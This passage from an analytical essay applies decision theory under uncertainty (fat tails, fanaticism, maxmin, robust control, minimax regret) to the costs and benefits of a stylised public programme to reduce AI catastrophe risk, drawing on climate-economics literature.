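Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the probabilities might have a fat tail but did not accept that marginal utility could be infinite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In his model, warming of T degrees leaves 1/(1 + T) of consumption, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. At η = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat tail. If marginal utility stops rising at 10°C, his formulas give about 12.6 with the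 thin tail and 12.8 with the fat tail. With a slightly lower cap, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution.

Pindyck also objected that many hazards would qualify for such spending, an argument he later developed with Ian Martin. Paying 10% of GDP to avoid each of twelve catastrophes would cost 120% of GDP.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that the infinity was "a side show" and that the real problem was lack of robustness. An analyst can always remove the infinity with a cap, but the answer then depends on the cap. Pindyck's own formulas show this. If marginal utility stops rising once 95% of consumption is gone, the thin tail gives 13.0 and the fat tail 20.1. Moving the cap to 99% leaves the thin-tail result at 13.0 but raises the fat-tail result to 62.6.

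In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) called the infinite result absurd and kept it only as a "cautionary tale" about leaving out extreme outcomes. That is a reasonable conclusion, and applied work supports it. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reports a study by the economist Simon Dietz that capped the possible loss at 99% of consumption. The average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was then between $224 and $445, depending on the discount rate, risk aversion and future emissions. A US government estimate from the same model was about $43. So extreme outcomes can raise a carbon price several times over without making it infinite, and ordinary assumptions such as the discount rate still matter.

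Weitzman argued that the existence of other hazards is no reason to ignore climate change. His 2009 list of comparable dangers included "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change more worrying than the rest. He was less worried about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, and about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless similar genetic changes. Neither reason applies to AI, since it has no record of past catastrophes and no natural process has tested it. By his criteria, AI belongs with climate change among the dangers whose tails people know least about.

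### Why the theorem does not carry over to extinction

The theorem applies only if the possible loss has no upper limit. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and the loss it would cause to people now alive is limited, to 12,000 units in the shared example. Disagreement about the probability can't raise the expected loss above that limit, because no probability exceeds 1. Averaging the rival estimates gives another probability, such as the 3.7% in the previous section. Outcomes worse than death, such as lasting misery under hostile AI systems, would raise the limit, but it would stay finite while people have ordinary lifespans.

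The divergence returns if the calculation includes an endless future. Growiec and Prettner note that, without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while one in which it eventually does has finite value. Any programme that makes endless survival slightly more likely would then be worth any sacrifice. The rule also could no longer rank programmes, since a 1% chance of infinite value and a 50% chance both have infinite expected value.

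Counting an unlimited future can also justify recklessness. Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and θ (risk aversion in Growiec and Prettner's model) is 0.7. Discounted utility then grows by 0.3 × 30% − 3% = 6% a year, so its total over time is infinite. Under their formula, the planner should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for that growth. If θ is above 1 and the discount rate is positive, the possible gain from AI and the possible loss from extinction are both finite.

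A finite future can be large enough to cause almost the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a trillion trillion would save 10^26 lives in expectation, compared with the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today.

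### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom with a finite version called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless the victim hands over some money. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm is so large that the expected loss still exceeds the sum demanded. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the mugger can name a larger harm.

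Pascal's mugging fails if the possible loss has a ceiling. If the worst possible outcome is the death of everyone alive, valued at a loss of 12,000 units, then removing a one in a trillion chance of it is worth 0.000000012 units, or about $3,600 for the whole United States. The 20-unit programme would remove only a fifth of the risk, so the loss would have to be about eight billion times as large to justify the programme at that probability.

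Without a ceiling, a government that followed the expected value rule could have to spend its whole budget on the largest disaster anyone described. It would also face warnings that support opposite policies, such as that AI research will provoke a hostile power somewhere in the universe, or that stopping the research will. When the probabilities are around one in a trillion, nobody has evidence about which is more likely, so the calculation depends on arbitrary guesses. Even someone who accepts the rule in principle therefore has a practical reason to distrust such arguments.

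### For and against fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter, with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The expected value rule favours the research, a conclusion most people find absurd.

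Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone trades a certain good for a 99% chance of a far greater one, then trades that for a slightly smaller chance of something greater still. After about 2,750 such trades, each cutting the probability by 1%, the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject at least one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. If they reject a trade however large the prize, they must hold that, for some pair of nearly equal probabilities, no increase in the prize can make up for the slightly lower chance of winning it.

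One way to avoid fanaticism is bounded utility, where the value of an outcome approaches a ceiling as more good is added. No prize can then make up for a sufficiently small probability. Wilkinson objects that the value of extra lives would depend on how much good the world already contains, including in the distant past. A government might need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before it could decide whether to protect future generations. Wilkinson defends this objection against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The objection applies to a ceiling on the total value of the world. The ceiling in the shared example comes instead from leaving future people out of the calculation, which raises an ethical problem of its own.

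Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested about one in two quadrillion, which is lower by a factor of 200 billion. Whatever the threshold, whether an event falls below it depends on how finely people divide the event into scenarios. A 1% chance of catastrophe can be divided into ten million scenarios with a probability of one in a billion each, and someone who ignored every one of them would ignore the whole danger.

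Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. A person must choose one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney aims to make gambles on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs optional instead of required.

### Small probabilities and small changes in probability

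Trying to prevent extinction is rarely a gamble on a tiny probability like the gambles in these examples. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares it to voting. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning already, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity has some substantial chance of surviving AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and a donor or government can change that chance a little.

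Ignoring small probabilities does not settle such cases, because neither survival nor extinction has a small probability. Bounding utility may not settle them either, because moving a little probability from a very bad outcome to a very good one can still be worth more than a modest but certain benefit. Tarsney also proves that anyone who always refuses such trades must give up at least one of three very plausible principles: preferences should not run in circles, people should prefer options that are clearly better in a basic sense, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some options can't be ranked, so that reason neither requires nor forbids the gamble.

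The shared example shows how an ordinary decision can involve a tiny probability. At a 1% probability of catastrophe, the whole programme costs about $6 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the reduction is proportional to spending, one person's $2,000 contribution lowers the risk by less than one in a trillion. It would be strange to call the programme sensible but every contribution to it fanatical. A government should therefore judge the programme as a whole, including how likely it is to work.

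### One per cent and one in a trillion

A 1% chance is slightly higher than the chance of tossing seven heads in a row, and one in a trillion is about the chance of tossing forty in a row. A society that faces a hundred separate dangers of 1% each should expect about one of them to happen, so it will see whether its precautions were reasonable. It will almost certainly never get that feedback on dangers of one in a trillion.

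The worry about fanaticism has no sharp starting point. Low probability alone does not raise it, since NASA spends money on an asteroid danger of about two in a million per year, drawing on known orbits and a record of past impacts. For a danger without such evidence, it is reasonable to become suspicious somewhere below one in a million, because nobody can then distinguish the estimate from zero or say with any confidence whether a given measure would help or harm. Suspicion should be strongest when the case for spending holds only because the stakes keep growing to offset the shrinking probability.

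The disputed estimates for AI are far higher than that. The lowest in the shared example, 0.1%, is a billion times one in a trillion. The programme costs more than it gains at 0.1% but passes the cost-benefit test at 1%.

Everyday language and intuition both blur the difference between very small probabilities and larger ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because the word suggests something very small and he estimates the probability at around 10%. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and in which jurors convicted just as often when the main evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Intuition is therefore poor evidence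 that a probability is too small to matter.

A sceptic can rightly reply that a mugger could also claim a probability of 1%, and that a number does not deserve belief merely because someone has stated it. But the superforecasters, the sceptical side in the 2022 tournament, still gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.38%. Uncertainty about who is right also makes a tiny overall probability hard to defend. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably one in a trillion, but allows a 1% chance that the 1% estimate is correct, has an overall probability of about 0.01%. To bring their overall probability down to one in a trillion, they would have to give the 1% estimate a weight of less than one in ten billion. At 0.01%, removing a fifth of the danger is worth 0.24 units, or about $72 billion for the United States. This is far too little to justify the shared programme but well above what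 governments and private funders now spend.

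## Ambiguity aversion and the worst case

The expected value rule treats a 3.7% chance of catastrophe the same way whether every expert agrees on 3.7% or it is only the average of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. But most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, as Ellsberg showed with his urn example, and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. The three main ways to build it into a decision all give extra influence to the estimates under which an option does badly.

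### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the simplest of the three in 1989. The decision-maker draws up a set C of defensible probabilities but puts no weights on them. The value of an option a is its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set:

V(a) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(a)].

The maxmin expected utility rule is to choose the option with the highest V. In the shared example, utility is minus the loss in units.

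| Probability without the programme | Expected result without it | Expected result with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −12 | −29.6 |
| 1% | −120 | −116 |
| 10% | −1,200 | −980 |

The 10% estimate is the least favourable for both options. A government using maxmin therefore compares −980 with −1,200 and funds the programme.

If the programme might do nothing, its worst case is a 10% danger that stays at 10% after the government has spent 20 units, which gives −1,220. The worst case without the programme is still −1,200, so the government does not fund it. The government decides against funding once the programme's lowest credible effectiveness falls below one sixtieth, or about 1.7%.

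Under maxmin, sceptics can block the programme by showing that it might achieve nothing, but not by arguing that the danger is small, as long as the 10% estimate stays in the set. It is easy to show that the programme might achieve nothing because nobody has measured how well AI safety spending works.

Maxmin also doesn't determine which estimates belong in the set. If Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% counts as defensible, the rule would justify paying up to 2,398 units, or 24 years of GDP, for a programme that was sure to remove a fifth of the danger.

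### The smooth model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005. The decision-maker puts a weight wᵢ on each estimate, as under the expected value rule, and works out the expected utility Uᵢ(a) of option a if that estimate is right. A function φ then adjusts these expected utilities before the decision-maker averages them:

V(a) = φ⁻¹(w₁φ(U₁(a)) + w₂φ(U₂(a)) + …).

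If φ is a straight line, this is the expected value rule. If φ gets flatter as expected utility rises, an estimate below the average lowers V by more than one equally far above the average raises it, so the decision-maker dislikes disagreement between the estimates. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

This section applies φ(U) = −exp(−U/1,000) with equal weights to the shared example. The table shows the programme's net gain in units, first when its effectiveness is certain to be 20%, then when it is equally likely to be 0% or 40%.

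| Rule | Effectiveness 20% | Effectiveness 0% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +68.8 | +68.8 |
| Smooth model | +125 | +109 |
| Maxmin | +220 | −20 |

If the programme's effectiveness is known, the smooth model gives about the same result as the expected value rule at a probability of 6%. Doubt about its effectiveness lowers the gain slightly but doesn't reverse the decision, whereas under maxmin it does. But to use the smooth model, the government needs weights for the estimates, and critics of expected value calculations say nobody has them.

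### Robust control

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a third method from engineering, where designers want a control system to work even if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) describes the method as a game and applies it to climate policy. In the game, a planner chooses a policy, and a "malevolent player" then picks the worst model for that policy but faces a penalty for departing from the planner's best guess.

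Let w be the planner's baseline weights on the estimates and q the opponent's. The value of a policy is

V(a) = min over q of [the sum of qᵢUᵢ(a) + ξ × the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/wᵢ)].

The second sum, called relative entropy, measures how far q is from w. ξ scales the penalty for moving q away from w, so a smaller ξ represents a more worried planner. The opponent does best by making each qᵢ proportional to wᵢ × exp(−Uᵢ/ξ), which shifts weight towards the estimates with the worst results.

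Putting these weights into the formula gives V(a) = −ξ ln(the sum of wᵢ × exp(−Uᵢ/ξ)). With ξ = 1,000, this is exactly the smooth model in the table above. Before the government acts, the opponent raises the weight on the 10% estimate from a third to 61%.

Robust control can go further than the smooth model, because the opponent may distort the probabilities inside a single model as well as the weights between models. A poorly chosen penalty can then produce extreme probabilities. If ξ is 1,000 units and the opponent can alter the chance of extinction directly, a baseline of 0.1% becomes 99.4%, because the loss of 12,000 units is twelve times the penalty.

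A planner should therefore examine the distorted probabilities before trusting the answer. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) publish the worst-case probabilities from their climate model for several values of ξ so that readers can judge whether each is plausible. They decline to recommend a value because they think researchers should not choose a society's level of aversion.

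### Why aversion can reduce prevention

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that a society that dislikes ambiguity should spend more on some kinds of protection, but not on prevention.

Ambiguity aversion always raises what people will pay to eliminate a risk, because doing so also removes the uncertainty about its probability. It also raises spending on reducing the size of a loss when the probability of that loss is uncertain. Sprinklers, for example, are most useful if fires turn out to be common, which is the case that most worries an ambiguity-averse owner.

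For prevention, Alary and colleagues consider a measure that takes the same number of percentage points off every estimate. An ambiguity-averse person acts as though the loss had a higher probability, p̂, than the average estimate. The most they will pay per unit of probability removed is

[u(w) − u(w − L)] / [p̂ × u′(w − L) + (1 − p̂) × u′(w)],

where w is wealth and L the loss. The top line is the benefit of avoiding the loss, and p̂ does not appear in it. The bottom line is the value of the money spent. A higher p̂ puts more weight on the state where the person has suffered the loss and needs the money badly, so the bottom line grows and the person pays less.

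For the homeowner with $400,000 who could lose $300,000 in a fire, the effect is tiny. A small cut in the chance of fire is worth about $3,960 per percentage point if p̂ is 1%, and about $3,922 if p̂ is 2%.

Extinction reverses the effect because there would be no survivors who need the money. The denominator is then only (1 − p̂) × u′(w), which shrinks as p̂ rises, so an ambiguity-averse society should pay slightly more for each point of extinction risk removed. The result that ambiguity aversion discourages prevention therefore applies only to catastrophes that leave survivors poorer.

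### Spending that helps under the worst estimates

Few real programmes lower every estimate by the same number of percentage points. Alary and colleagues prove a more general result (Lemma 1) that covers programmes that don't. Ambiguity aversion raises spending when an extra dollar achieves most under the estimates that give the lowest expected utility, and reduces spending when an extra dollar achieves least under those estimates. If neither pattern holds across all the estimates, ambiguity aversion can raise or reduce spending.

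Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1% under one model and 9% under another, and the models have equal weight. Three measures each lower the average probability from 5% to 4.5%, so each is worth 60 units under the expected value rule. The smooth model in the table uses the same φ as before.

| Measure | Probabilities afterwards | Expected value | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
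| One point off the 9% model only | 1% and 8% | 60 | 85 | 120 |
| Half a point off both models | 0.5% and 8.5% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One point off the 1% model only | 0% and 9% | 60 | 32 | 0 |

The first measure narrows the gap between the models' estimates, and the last widens it. Under maxmin, reducing the probability of catastrophe to zero in the optimistic model has no value, because the probability in the pessimistic model is still 9%.

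Alignment research may achieve least where alignment is hardest, because methods that work on an easier problem may fail on a harder one. Ambiguity-averse people give extra weight to this worst case, so they could come to oppose the research they most want to succeed.

The lemma shows how far the research's effectiveness must fall between the easier world and the harder one before it achieves less in the harder one. Its benefit is the number of percentage points it removes from the probability of catastrophe. Removing 27.5% of a 1% danger lowers that probability by 0.275 points, and so does removing 2.75% of a 10% danger. If the danger is 1% in the easier world and 10% in the harder one, effectiveness must therefore fall by more than a factor of ten.

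An earlier variant of the shared programme removes 5% of the danger if the 10% estimate is right and 27.5% otherwise. Its net gain is 12 units under the expected value rule, 24 under the smooth model and 40 under maxmin, so ambiguity aversion still strengthens the case for the programme. If the research were useless in the hardest world, maxmin would reject it and the smooth model would value it at less than its average benefit.

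Ambiguity aversion may matter more for choosing between safety measures than for setting the total budget. Between two measures with the same average effect, it favours the one that still works if alignment proves very hard. The ability to halt a dangerous training run is plausibly such a measure, since it doesn't depend on having solved alignment. Refinements of methods that already work on today's models are more likely to help if alignment proves easier.

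### Paying in advance

Timing again changes the result for prevention. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of a young person who takes up sport to avoid a heart attack in old age. The person makes the effort years before learning the outcome, so they judge its burden by their present circumstances, and ambiguity about the future affects only the benefit.

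Berger shows that ambiguity aversion then raises prevention if people's aversion to ambiguity doesn't increase as their prospects improve (which Berger calls ambiguity prudence) and the preventive effort doesn't widen the disagreement between the estimates.

The table combines Berger's results with those for a single period, in which people pay for prevention and face the loss at the same time. It assumes that the loss leaves people alive but poorer.

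| What the effort does to the estimates | Cost and loss in one period | Cost paid earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the same number of points off each | Less prevention | The same or more |
| Takes the same fraction off each | More | More |
| Takes the most points off the lowest estimates | Less | Either |

In the first row, the answer under advance payment is "the same" if aversion stays constant as prospects improve and "more" if it declines. The one-period answer in the middle row comes from the economist Arthur Snow.

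Berger's version fits AI safety better because the spending comes first. The shared programme reduces every estimate by the same fraction, so it belongs in the middle row, where both versions give the same result.

Berger considers it implausible that effort would widen the disagreement, but research that solves only the easy version of alignment would widen it. The model also leaves out saving. Hofmann and Peter found that the one-period results for risk aversion held again once people could save, and the same might happen here.

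### What climate models find

Economists have tested ambiguity aversion most thoroughly on climate policy. Their answers all point towards more caution, but they differ greatly about how much.

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, applied the smooth model to disagreement about how strongly the planet responds to carbon and how much damage warming does. They started with equal weights on a mild and a severe damage curve. Ambiguity aversion accounted for roughly half of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more ton of emissions. This large effect came from a modest distortion of the weights. Even a century ahead, the weight on the mild curve had fallen only from 50% to 42%, although the planner also shifted weight towards a more sensitive climate.

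The 2026 model by Barnett and colleagues uses robust control and adds research into a clean technology that would end emissions. The planner doesn't know when the research will succeed. The table gives results for the starting year, with the cost of warming in the model's own units.

| Aversion | Social cost of warming | Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) | Research spending (share of output) |
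|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 9.32 | 0.63% |
| Less | 94.6 | 9.01 | 1.44% |
| More | 187.3 | 8.48 | 3.34% |

The cost of warming more than triples and research spending rises fivefold, but the planner cuts emissions by only 9%. Most of the increase in the cost of warming comes from doubt about when the technology will arrive. At the higher level of aversion, that doubt alone raises the cost to 133.4, while disagreement among the 144 climate models by itself leaves it almost unchanged at 54.6.

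These levels of aversion are high. For some of the results, they are mathematically equivalent to risk aversion of 11 and 21, both above the usual range.

Research spending rises with ambiguity aversion only up to a point. In a simplified version of the model, where the only uncertainty is about the technology, research spending is 0.75% of output with no aversion, rises to 2.88%, and then falls to 1.55% at the most extreme setting.

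Barnett and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. As aversion grows, the planner becomes more pessimistic about when the breakthrough will come, which makes research less attractive. The median expected wait rises from 33 years to 43 and then 66. But success would also end an uncertainty the planner fears, and a more averse planner values that more. The second effect is larger until the pessimism about success becomes extreme.

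Like the clean technology, alignment research might fail for decades or might remove most of the danger. The climate result suggests that moderate ambiguity aversion should raise spending on it, but that extreme aversion could make a planner too pessimistic about its success to fund as much.

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which the climate shifts into a worse state. In their 2012 working paper *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger found that possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Aversion to ambiguity about the threshold could in theory strengthen or weaken this effect. In the published version, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that ambiguity aversion raised the tax "only by a small amount".

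The theory gives no definite answer because policy affects both the chance of crossing the threshold and how well off people are before and after crossing it. The tipping point itself mattered more than uncertainty about where it is. The parallel for AI would be that treating catastrophe as a serious possibility changes the budget far more than choosing between two ways of handling rival estimates.

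Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni study disagreement between experts in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*. They used experts' estimates of the probability of climate catastrophes and separated two reasons for acting more cautiously: how much society dislikes uncertainty between models, and how much the models disagree. Berger's business school, IÉSEG (2017), summarised the lesson as a need to revise current emissions targets. The same separation would be useful for AI, because wide disagreement is a reason for caution only if society is averse to it, though people often treat it as a reason by itself.

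### Worst-case reasoning in regulation

Officials rarely use any of these formulas. Many know a looser idea, the precautionary principle, which in its common form holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify failing to prevent serious harm. Critics object that the principle doesn't specify how much to spend or which harms count. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Daniel Farber have tried to make worst-case reasoning precise enough for regulators.

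*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) starts with cases that need no special rule for unknown probabilities. A government should adopt a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This break-even method can't settle whether to fund the shared programme, because the programme's break-even probability of 0.83% lies inside the disputed range.

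When break-even analysis fails, officials may turn to maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities altogether. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule reasonable under three conditions:

1. People have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

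Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second.

Sunstein accepts the logic but thinks its conditions are rarely all met. The advice is trivial if caution costs almost nothing, and real disputes are about expensive precautions. Regulators also usually know something about the probabilities, perhaps that the chance of harm is between 1% and 5%. Sunstein therefore recommends maximin mainly when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require very large sacrifices. Even so, he endorses strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability,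 including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Rawls's third condition clearly holds for AI. The first holds in part, since the probabilities are unreliable but not completely unknown. Whether the second holds depends on the policy. A country could spend 2% of GDP for ten years and remain rich, but giving up advanced AI might mean giving up cures for major diseases.

Literal maximin is also useless for judging the shared programme, because the worst outcome is extinction with or without it. That outcome is valued at −12,020 with the programme and −12,000 without it, so the rule rejects the spending. It would reject any costly measure that made extinction less likely but still possible. Maxmin expected utility avoids this because it compares expected results, so anyone who defends prevention by pointing to the worst case needs that version of the rule.

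Farber is more optimistic about formal tools. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticised US government guidance from 2003 for treating dangers without known probabilities as an afterthought. Farber considers maximin too blunt and the smooth model too hard to apply when nobody can weight the estimates, and recommends a compromise called α-maxmin:

V(a) = α × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility).

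An official has to decide only which best and worst cases are worth considering and how pessimistic to be. Farber values this method because the number α makes explicit a value judgment that technical analysis might hide.

In the shared example with a known effectiveness of 20%, the programme passes α-maxmin if α is above 7.4%, so even a fairly optimistic official would fund it. But if the programme might do nothing, it fails at every value of α, because it lowers the worst result from −1,200 to −1,220 and the best from −12 to −29.6. The case in which it prevents the most harm, by reducing a 10% danger to 8%, lies between these extremes and so doesn't affect the decision. Farber mentions a variant that adds a term for the middle of the range, which would partly correct this, but it requires better knowledge of the middle than many agencies have.

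### When precaution has a worst case

Sunstein mainly warns that eliminating a worst case can impose heavy costs, destroy large benefits (which he calls "miracles") or create new dangers whose probability is also unknown.

A government might consider a complete halt to advanced AI instead of the prevention programme. If AI would bring benefits worth between 0 and 2,000 units, and the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%, going ahead has an expected result between −1,200 and +1,988, while halting has a result of zero. Maxmin favours halting because it compares only the worst cases. α-maxmin also gives weight to the best case, in which halting would lose AI's benefits, so it favours halting only if α is above 62%.

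If a halt could fail, even maxmin may oppose it. A halt in one country might hand the lead to a less careful developer abroad and raise the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The worst expected result of halting is then −1,800, which is worse than that of going ahead. Someone can therefore change the decision by adding one alarming scenario to either side of the comparison, and maxmin offers no way to give that scenario less weight than the others.

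Maximin can also misdirect a limited budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many dangers of unknown probability and an equal number that it understands, some of which are 90% likely to happen. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

These objections limit worst-case reasoning but don't defeat all of it. It works best when a measure has a bounded cost, a low chance of backfiring and a clear benefit under the pessimistic estimates. Paying for independent tests of AI systems before release probably qualifies. The possible losses are far larger both from a worldwide halt and from forgoing one, so pessimism about AI isn't enough to settle whether a halt is wise.

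### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Followers of the statistician Leonard Savage hold that a rational person always acts on some probability, even if it is only a personal one. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty for this reason. If people's choices always reveal the probabilities they assign, there is no ambiguity for them to be averse to.

Sunstein replies that people's choices can reveal a probability without their having grounds for it. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. The reply is fair, but it shows only that one's best guesses may be poor, not that averaging them is a mistake.

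A more serious objection is that ambiguity-averse people can't stick to their plans. Suppose experts agree that the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. A free inspection will classify the most advanced AI system as type A or type B, which are equally likely. One type carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other carries none, but nobody knows which is which.

Before the inspection, a government using maxmin rejects the shared programme because the expected loss is 60 units without it and 68 with it. After the inspection, whatever the result, the probability could be 0% or 1%. The government uses the worse figure, 1%, which gives an expected loss of 120 without the programme and 116 with it. It therefore funds the programme it had rejected, although it has learned nothing useful from the classification.

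A government that foresees this will refuse the inspection, and should be willing to pay up to 8 units to prevent it. Under the expected value rule, free information can never make a person worse off by their own standards. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made cases like this inspection central to a critique of ambiguity aversion. They argued that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour most people would regard as irrational, and that choices in Ellsberg's experiment might be mistakes.

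Defenders answer that the government could commit in advance to ignoring the classification, though a later government might not feel bound. It could also choose its set of probabilities so that such reversals never arise. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out the condition the set must meet. In this example, the set would have to include an overall probability of 1%, which means discarding the one thing the experts agreed on.

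Robust control usually avoids these reversals because the planner solves the problem step by step. However, it oddly implies that the planner prefers to learn the outcome early, even when the information is of no use. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this implication but regard it as a side issue, and they accept that others may disagree.

Farber offers a more practical defence: outside the laboratory, when two models have completely different implications, it is a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both. This is a good reason to distrust the models, and it applies well to AI. But it is a clearer reason to add worse possibilities, and perhaps better ones, to the analysis than to adopt any particular formula for ambiguity aversion.

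When a government acts on ambiguity aversion, other people also bear the expected loss. If we drop the 10% estimate and weight the other two equally, the programme loses 6.8 units on average, but it is still justified under maxmin because it gains 4 units if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. A person may reasonably spend their own money on peace of mind, but an official who spends $6 trillion of public money this way needs to explain why citizens should accept a lower expected result in exchange for protection in case the higher estimate is right.

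## Minimax regret

A government that funds the shared programme because of the most alarming estimate has to explain why it accepted a lower expected result. Minimax regret gives it a different justification. Under this rule, the government works out the most each option could fall short of the best available choice, and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

### Regret in the shared example

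The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied worst-case decisions. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as follows. Let w(a, s) be the welfare that option a produces if state s is the true one. The regret of a in s is

R(a, s) = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(a, s),

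where d ranges over all the available options. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret, across all the states, is smallest. "Regret" here means a shortfall and has nothing to do with how anyone feels.

In the shared example, the states are the three estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

| Option | Regret if 0.1% is right | Regret if 1% is right | Regret if 10% is right | Largest regret |
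|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme | 17.6 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Do not fund it | 0 | 4 | 220 | 220 |

Funding risks wasting 17.6 units, while not funding risks missing a gain of 220, so the government funds the programme.

It may also be able to fund part of the programme. Suppose a fraction f of the money buys the same fraction of the benefit. The regret is then 17.6f if the low estimate is right and 220(1 − f) if the high one is. As f rises, the first grows and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

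f = 220 / (220 + 17.6) = 92.6%.

The largest regret falls to 16.3 units. If the highest credible probability is 1% instead of 10%, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 17.6), or about 19%. A government that could only fund everything or nothing would then fund nothing.

When the benefit is proportional to spending, the expected value rule leads to full funding or none, except in an exact tie. Minimax regret leads to partial funding because it guards against both spending too much and spending too little. The fraction funded depends somewhat on the returns, and is about 86% of the original programme if the benefit grows with the square root of spending.

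Doubt about whether the programme works makes little difference. If it might achieve nothing, the government could waste all 20 units, and the fraction becomes 220 / 240, or about 92%. Under maxmin, the same doubt is enough to stop the spending.

### Evidence of unknown quality

Savage called Wald's worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic". In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski adds that someone who uses the rule to choose a medical treatment ignores the trial data.

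Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, explain why minimax regret avoids this. Suppose a person thinks a claim is 50% likely and sees one test that supports it. The test's accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%. Under a worst-case rule, the person assumes the test is worthless and stays at 50%. Under minimax regret, with errors measured by their squares, the person moves to 75%, halfway between the right belief if the test is worthless (50%) and the right belief if it is perfect (100%).

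The cautious person treats a large body of evidence as weaker than it is. If the tests have any value, the person eventually learns the truth from more tests of the same kind, but slowly. After n tests, the remaining error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), where C is a constant, while for someone who knows how accurate the tests are, it shrinks exponentially in n.

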